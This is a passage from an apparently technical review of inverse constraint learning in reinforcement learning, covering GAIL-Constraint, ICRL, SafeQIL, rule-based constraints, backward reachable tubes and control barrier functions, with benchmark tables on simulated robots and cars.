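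Like GAIL-Constraint, ICRL can only penalise, but its penalty on good behaviour is close to zero, so a learner that behaves like the expert keeps nearly all of the known reward at every step. Since both signals have the same sign, the benefit comes from where ICRL's penalty is zero. The binary classifier does not keep the penalty on good behaviour near zero, and with a constrained policy step the learner can meet its budget by stopping sooner.

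The results on clean recordings fit this account fairly well. The table groups the benchmark's tasks by whether an episode can end before the time limit. Reward is the total before the first violation, and percentages are shares of episodes with a violation.

| Task | Can end early | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | no | 3,478; 0% | 3,025; 40% |
| Ant | no | 7,214; 0% | 8,546; 0% |
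| Swimmer | no | 578; 42% | 64; 88% |
| Walker | yes | 28; 0% | 127; 19% |
| Pendulum | yes | 0.85; 100% | 1.02; 73% |
| Highway, speed limit | yes | −19; 14% | 1; 31% |
| Highway, following distance | yes | −17; 19% | 2; 41% |

GAIL-Constraint earned less reward than ICRL in all four tasks that can end early, and more in two of the three that can't. On the pendulum, the difference is well within the noise. The most direct evidence comes from the highway tasks, where GAIL-Constraint's cars left the road much more often than those of the other methods. An always-negative signal would encourage this if leaving the road ends the trip. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes the low rewards more generally to adding penalties directly to the reward, but the results of IRL-Plus suggest that such penalties need not be harmful.

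The same idea may help explain why the L2 penalty and leaky activation in IRL-Plus helped most on the walker, where an episode ends when the robot loses its balance. If good steps were not penalized, the policy would have less incentive to end the episode early by falling over.

The table also shows that GAIL-Constraint broke the rule less often than ICRL in five of the seven tasks, so with clean data ICRL's advantage was more in reward than in safety. The benchmark's own method, VICRL, learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is, instead of a single value, and trains a learner to satisfy constraints sampled from it. VICRL had fewer violations than ICRL in six of the seven tasks. Both methods learn only prohibitions, so this gain comes from modeling uncertainty. The gain did not fully carry over to faulty demonstrations, where ICRL was more robust than VICRL.

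### Where the "not expert" samples come from

A classifier also needs examples of behaviour the expert would avoid, and the choice of examples matters a great deal. GAIL, AIRL and ICRL all take them from the learner's own trajectories, so each needs a simulator in which the learner can produce such behaviour.

Kim and colleagues tested this by keeping the constraint-learning step and changing only the source of the learner's data. Their method retrains the learner against each new constraint for ten rounds. The alternative, which they adapted from a method by Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay, starts from a copy of the expert, explores with an entropy bonus, keeps the trajectories with higher reward than the expert's, and fits the constraint once. The costs below are the learner's true cost minus the expert's, averaged over three seeds.

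| Task | Source of samples | Constraint error | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position limit | explored once | 0.311 | 1,958 |
| Position limit | retrained for ten rounds | 0.000 | −134 |
| Velocity limit | explored once | 0.246 | 135 |
| Velocity limit | retrained for ten rounds | 0.006 | 22 |

In the velocity task, the error after the first round of retraining was 0.249, about the same as with the single exploration, so nearly all of the improvement came from later rounds. AIRL and GAIL also retrain the learner repeatedly, so the advantage comes from the adversarial training they share with constraint learning.

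SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (May 2026), still collects its samples by running the learner, but it evaluates each state separately. It replaces the task reward with a penalty only in states that its discriminator classifies as unsafe. In ICRL, one possibly unsafe step can cause the whole trajectory to be treated as unsafe, in which case a learner that has made a mistake gains nothing by returning to safety.

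SafeQIL also limits how attractive an unfamiliar action may look. The algorithm estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the discriminator doubts that $s$ is safe, the algorithm finds the closest state $s^*$ in the demonstrations, with the expert's action there, and adds the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;Q(s,a)-\hat Q^*\big)^2,\qquad \hat Q^*=r(s^*,a^*)+\gamma Q(s'^*,a'^*).$$

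The starred quantities come from the demonstration, and a prime marks the next step. If the demonstrated action is worth 9 and the learner values the doubtful action at 12, the loss is 9 and pushes the estimate down. An estimate of 7 produces no loss. So the learner can explore a doubtful state on its way back to safety, but it has no incentive to choose that state over a demonstrated one nearby.

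This limit compares a shortcut with what the expert did, so unlike a fixed penalty, it does not depend on the size of the shortcut's reward. It relies partly on the restriction to penalties, because the design assumes that the safety reward is never positive. The comparison with the nearest demonstration is an additional safeguard, but it needs a sensible measure of distance between states. It may also preserve the expert's mistakes, because the discriminator classifies a forbidden state as safe if it appears in the demonstrations.

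CF-KKT (Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) takes its "not expert" samples from a learned model of the environment, so no robot has to perform them. Training is safer because of where the samples come from, and a GAIL-style discriminator could in principle take its samples from such a model too.

CF-KKT assumes that demonstrations are locally optimal, so it does not tolerate clumsy experts. If a demonstration is noisy, as Kim and colleagues' are, a trajectory with higher reward may be a steadier walk rather than one that violates a constraint. The dynamics model is also learned only from states the expert visited, so its predictions are likely to become less reliable the further a counterfactual is from the demonstrations.

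## Is a constraint network easier to interpret than a learned reward?

Anyone using a learned constraint on a real robot will want to check it first. Baert's doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), gives a practical reason. Recordings of people in traffic include some who tailgate or speed up when the light turns orange, and an engineer needs to know whether the robot has learned to do the same.

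### What the numbers mean

The engineer can read each output of a constraint network by itself, as allowed or forbidden, because a cost of zero marks an action as allowed. A learned reward only makes sense next to other rewards. Adding 5 to the value of every route would leave the driver's choices unchanged, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning. On the three routes, AIRL's function ended at −0.31 on B and −1.31 on C, although both are allowed.

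Shaping, which without discounting adds $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, makes rewards harder still to read, because a learned reward can look quite unlike the true one and produce the same driving. A hard constraint leaves much less room for this. Suppose a road between villages $a$ and $b$ is open both ways, so its true cost is zero in each direction. Shaping would add $\Phi(b)-\Phi(a)$ on the way out and subtract the same amount on the way back. One of the two costs would then be negative unless $\Phi(a)=\Phi(b)$, and a cost that can only penalise has no negative values. The sign restriction therefore rules out shaping wherever a driver can go and come back by legal moves. (A network with a leaky activation, as in IRL-Plus, can output negative costs, so it loses this protection.)

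A constraint can also be drawn as a region on a map. Kim and colleagues tested whether learned constraints would match the true ones, using a simulated ant that earns reward for moving in the positive $x$ direction. In one task, the ant's speed had to stay at or below 0.75. In the other, it had to keep $0.5x-y\le0$, so it had to move at least half a metre sideways for every metre forward. The learned constraint could only be a linear function of velocity or position, and it converged to the true one in both tasks during training. An engineer could compare the results directly with a speed limit or a line on the floor.

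Kim and colleagues attribute this success to the restricted class of functions and call deep networks less interpretable. Their maze constraint was a deep network, but they turned it into a readable map by evaluating it at points in each grid cell and applying a threshold. This works for a floor plan with two coordinates, but not for a network that takes in all 113 numbers of the ant's state.

### Constraints written as rules

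Some researchers replace the network with a rule in words or symbols. Baert argues in a thesis that one forbidden state-action pair is easy to understand but a long list of them is not. A learner driver doesn't memorise every off-road position, because the rule "stay on the road" covers them all and applies on other roads too.

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, build such rules in a loop. They train a policy on the nominal reward and compare its behaviour with the recordings to infer a constraint. A rule-induction program then searches for a general logical rule that separates the forbidden examples from the observed ones. The actions that the rule bans are removed from the agent's options, and the cycle repeats. The method produced compact sets of rules for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and for simulated road traffic. A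 learner that received the rules in advance trained faster and broke none of the norms, even while exploring. The rules are readable partly because of the background knowledge and limits on rule form that the researchers had to supply.

*Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, by the same team of Baert, Leroux and Simoens, extends the idea to continuous positions. An agent crosses a square area, part of which is closed, from the bottom left corner to the top right. The method first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the states the experts visited. It then trains an unconstrained agent. States that this agent visits but the autoencoder reconstructs badly are probably ones the experts avoided. A small network with three layers, of thresholds, "ands" and "ors", learns to recognise those states, and the researchers read a formula from its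 weights.

They also mixed in demonstrators who ignored the closure. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the learned and true regions divided by their combined area.

| Demonstrators ignoring the closure | Rule for the closed area | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $x<10.9$ and $y>7.6$ | 0.86 |
| 10% | $x<11$ and $y>6.2$ | 0.81 |
| 20% | $x<10$ and $y>4.4$ | 0.67 |
| 30% | $x<10$ and $y>13.8$ | 0.40 |

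The researchers conclude that the method tolerates up to 20% violators, although at that level the learned rule already closes a good deal of open ground. At 30%, the rule instead opens most of the closed area. This rule looks as tidy as the first, so a reader can't tell from its form that it is wrong. But someone who knows the site can read the rule and see that the closure doesn't begin at 13.8, which they couldn't have seen from the weights of an ordinary network.

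Other small classes of rules include decision trees, which Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) use in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Each node sets an interval for one feature, so the tree describes the safe set as a collection of boxes. The temporal-logic formulas of Cho and colleagues can also express the order of events. One of their examples requires the first state variable to stay below 1 until the second exceeds 2.

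Cho and colleagues chose logic because they find numerical constraints hard to interpret and to transfer, but their method has to search a large number of formulas. With $k$ state variables, there are already $6k+8k^2$ basic formulas, which is 44 for two variables and more than 100,000 for 113. They reduce the number by building formulas from only some of the variables, so somebody again has to decide which variables the rule may use.

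### Does the readability come from forbidding?

All these methods learn only prohibitions, but most of their readability seems to come from choosing among a small class of functions. The ICRL network for the ant also learns only prohibitions, yet nobody could draw or describe the region it forbids. Ziebart's model of taxi drivers learned a reward, and its 22 weights can still be read to see which roads and turns drivers preferred. In the second half of the thesis, Baert infers readable descriptions of tasks, some as temporal-logic formulas and others as reward machines, which are small diagrams that specify the reward an agent receives as it completes each stage.

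A simple function gives more information as a constraint than as a reward. As a reward, $y-0.5x$ would show which direction the ant prefers to walk, and adding 7 to it would not change that preference in an episode of fixed length. As a constraint, $0.5x-y\le0$ defines a boundary line on the floor, and adding 7 to the left side moves the line. The sign restriction and the budget turn the preference into a boundary that an engineer can measure.

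Kim et al. and Baert et al. evaluate their learned constraints by comparing them with the true ones. Neither group asks people to predict a robot's behaviour from a learned constraint and from a learned reward, so how much the constraint's boundary helps a human reader is still an open question.

### The network learns the point of no return

Even a constraint that is easy to read may describe something other than the rule the expert had in mind. Suppose a car must not hit a wall and can brake at up to 5 m/s². From speed $v$ it needs

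$$\frac{v^2}{2\times5}$$

metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. A careful driver is never 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, because even with full braking the car would hit it at about 4.5 m/s. A learner that cares only about speed will often be in that position. A network that compares the two learns to forbid it, although the car has not yet touched anything. At 10 m/s, the forbidden region starts 10 m before the wall.

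Control engineers call the wall the failure set. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the car can no longer avoid the wall. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, constraint learning recovers this larger set.

Their proof starts by comparing an expert who must avoid the wall with one who must avoid the whole tube. Any policy that enters the tube will later hit the wall, so avoiding the wall requires avoiding the tube. The wall is part of the tube, so avoiding the tube also means avoiding the wall. Both experts therefore have the same best policies, and no one can tell from recordings of safe driving which rule an expert was following.

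The rest of the proof concerns the classifier that separates an unconstrained learner from the expert. The classifier's output is infinite in any state that only the learner visits. The learner and the expert both have an entropy bonus, so the learner reaches every state and the expert reaches every state outside the tube. Since the expert never enters the tube, the output is infinite there and nowhere else.

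This result is closely related to shaping. Suppose the true cost is 1 for hitting the wall. Let $\Phi$ be 1 in the part of the tube before the wall and 0 everywhere else, and add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the cost. Entering the tube now costs 1, and then hitting the wall costs $1-1=0$. A crash still costs 1 in total, and no cost is negative. The sign restriction prevented shaping on the road between the villages because drivers could return. Drivers cannot back out of the tube, so the penalty can move from the crash to the last moment when the driver could have prevented it.

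Qadri and colleagues similarly liken the tube to a value function, which gives the expected long-run reward from a state, and the failure set to a reward. AIRL's $f$ likewise combines what the driver wants with how the roads are laid out.

### One wall, different brakes

A map of the tube reflects how hard the car can brake as well as where the wall is. At 10 m/s, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 5 m to stop, and one on a wet road that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. The map also reflects the expert's habits. If every recorded driver brakes at a gentle 2.5 m/s² in a car capable of 5 m/s², none is within 20 m of the wall at 10 m/s, so nothing in the demonstrations trains the network to allow a car that close at that speed.

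A constraint learned from one system can therefore be too cautious for another. The constraint from the car that brakes at 5 m/s² makes the car with better brakes stay 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, when 5 m would be enough. Qadri and colleagues expect this whenever the new system is more agile than the old one.

They also expect some excess caution when a moderately agile system passes its constraint to a sluggish one, because the sluggish system must avoid every state from which it would inevitably enter the old tube. The wall example involves no excess caution, since the car on the wet road has to begin braking at 20 m either way to stop in time. The map is still misleading, because it marks 15 m at 10 m/s as allowed. A learner that trains with the constraint on the wet road will discover that the car cannot stop in time from there, but an engineer will not learn this from the map alone.

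Qadri and colleagues tested their result on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle of radius 1. The car drifts forwards at 0.6, and disturbances can push it by up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, so it can reverse at 0.9 and escape. The sluggish version can change its speed by only 0.7, so it can reverse at only 0.1, too slowly to resist the disturbances. It also turns more slowly.

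They computed the true tube for each version with a numerical solver, then trained the multi-task constraint game on each version's demonstrations. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the plotted constraints resembled the corresponding tubes in both cases. This evidence is mainly visual, because the published accuracy scores, averaged over three seeds, compare the learned sets with the obstacle rather than the tubes.

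For a sufficiently agile system, the tube is almost the same as the failure set. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier work seemed to recover the true constraint because its test systems were often agile.

They propose recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. For cars braking at 2.5, 5 and 10 m/s², the common region at a speed of 10 m/s starts 5 m before the wall. This region is the tube of the best-braking car, so adding more ordinary cars would not bring the boundary closer to the wall. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. For example, a network given the car's position but not its speed cannot represent a stopping distance that grows with speed.

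### When the tube is what the engineer wants

A controller that has to prevent crashes needs to know the point of no return. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025) therefore treats Qadri and colleagues' result as an advantage. A control barrier function $B$ is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and the system must always have an action that satisfies

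$$\dot B+\alpha B\ge0.$$

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes, and in the simplest case $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The value of $B$ may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling as it reaches zero. A safety filter changes an ordinary controller's command only as much as needed to satisfy this condition.

For the car with 5 m/s² of braking, one can use $B=x-v^2/10$, where $x$ is the distance to the wall. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration to $5(B/v-1)$. At 10 m/s, the car may accelerate at up to 5 m/s² when it is 30 m away. At 20 m it may hold its speed but not increase it, at 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake fully. If the function were zero only at the wall, the car would brake too late.

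The 2025 method assumes known dynamics and uses a known reference controller in place of the nominal reward. It trains a constraint network to separate the expert's states from those of the filtered controller. The constraint network then labels simulated states as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns a barrier function from these labels. The table compares the resulting filters with filters trained on correct labels.

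| System | Learned labels: collisions; goal reached | Correct labels: collisions; goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%; 80.6% | 0%; 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%; 99.8% | 0.6%; 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8%; 97.6% | 0.3%; 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1%; 77.2% | 1.5%; 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as correct ones for the pendulum and the car, but clearly worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that trains the barrier function only in the last round. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3%. With an earlier method, which labels the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, the quadrotor collided in 75% of runs and the car in 69.3%.

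In the point robot's constraint map, the network correctly marked the obstacle as forbidden. This robot can stop instantly, so its tube is just the obstacle. The network also marked the outer parts of the map as forbidden, because the demonstrations were all near the obstacle. A reader can't tell from the map alone that the first area is a real constraint and the second reflects missing data.

In theory a constraint network outputs 0 or 1, but in practice its outputs can fall in between, so the boundary also depends on the threshold that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. The paper reports that performance is highly sensitive to this threshold and recommends choosing it by a search on validation data.

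### Attaching a confidence level

Subramanian and colleagues define those intermediate values. In their example of a car changing lanes, the feasibility of a trajectory is the fraction of people who would judge it safe. This fraction is unknown, so the algorithm represents the uncertainty with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. A network compares the trajectory with every demonstration and adds up the evidence for and against it. At a confidence level of 90%, the algorithm uses the value that the true fraction has a 90% chance of exceeding.

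Suppose four demonstrations support a trajectory and none count against it. The distribution's average is then 0.83, but the value at 90% confidence is only $0.1^{1/5}$, or 0.63. With 19 supporting demonstrations, the value at 90% confidence rises to 0.89. A plain constraint network might give the same output in both cases, so an engineer could not tell a well-supported permission from a guess.

The confidence level can also make a simple rule more useful. Subramanian and colleagues consider the minimum gap between two cars. At 90% confidence, the learned gap should have a 90% chance of being at least as large as the gap that is really needed. (Their published sentence has this comparison the other way round, but their definition of confidence implies this one.)

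Training on the simulated walker used 150 demonstrations and confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Violations and reward both fell as the confidence level rose. In a further test at 80% confidence, the method needed more demonstrations as the required reward rose in steps from 1,000 to 2,000.

They check the confidence level mostly through the learner's behaviour. At a 70% confidence level, violation rates fell below 30% on four of the five simulated robots, all but the pendulum. This evidence is indirect, because a policy can stay safe for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of its constraint. They also tested calibration more directly, using 250 allowed and 250 forbidden trajectories for each robot. If a method is well calibrated, about 80% of the trajectories it gives a 0.8 probability of being allowed are in fact allowed. Their method was better calibrated on four robots than VICRL,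 which also learns a distribution over constraints, and about equal to it on the pendulum.

A constraint that forbids everything would satisfy any confidence level, so the level is informative only alongside the reward that the constraint still permits. Subramanian and colleagues note that a high confidence level does not guarantee a policy free of violations. Their constraint is a large network that compares whole trajectories, so an engineer can find out how cautious it is and still be unable to read what it forbids.
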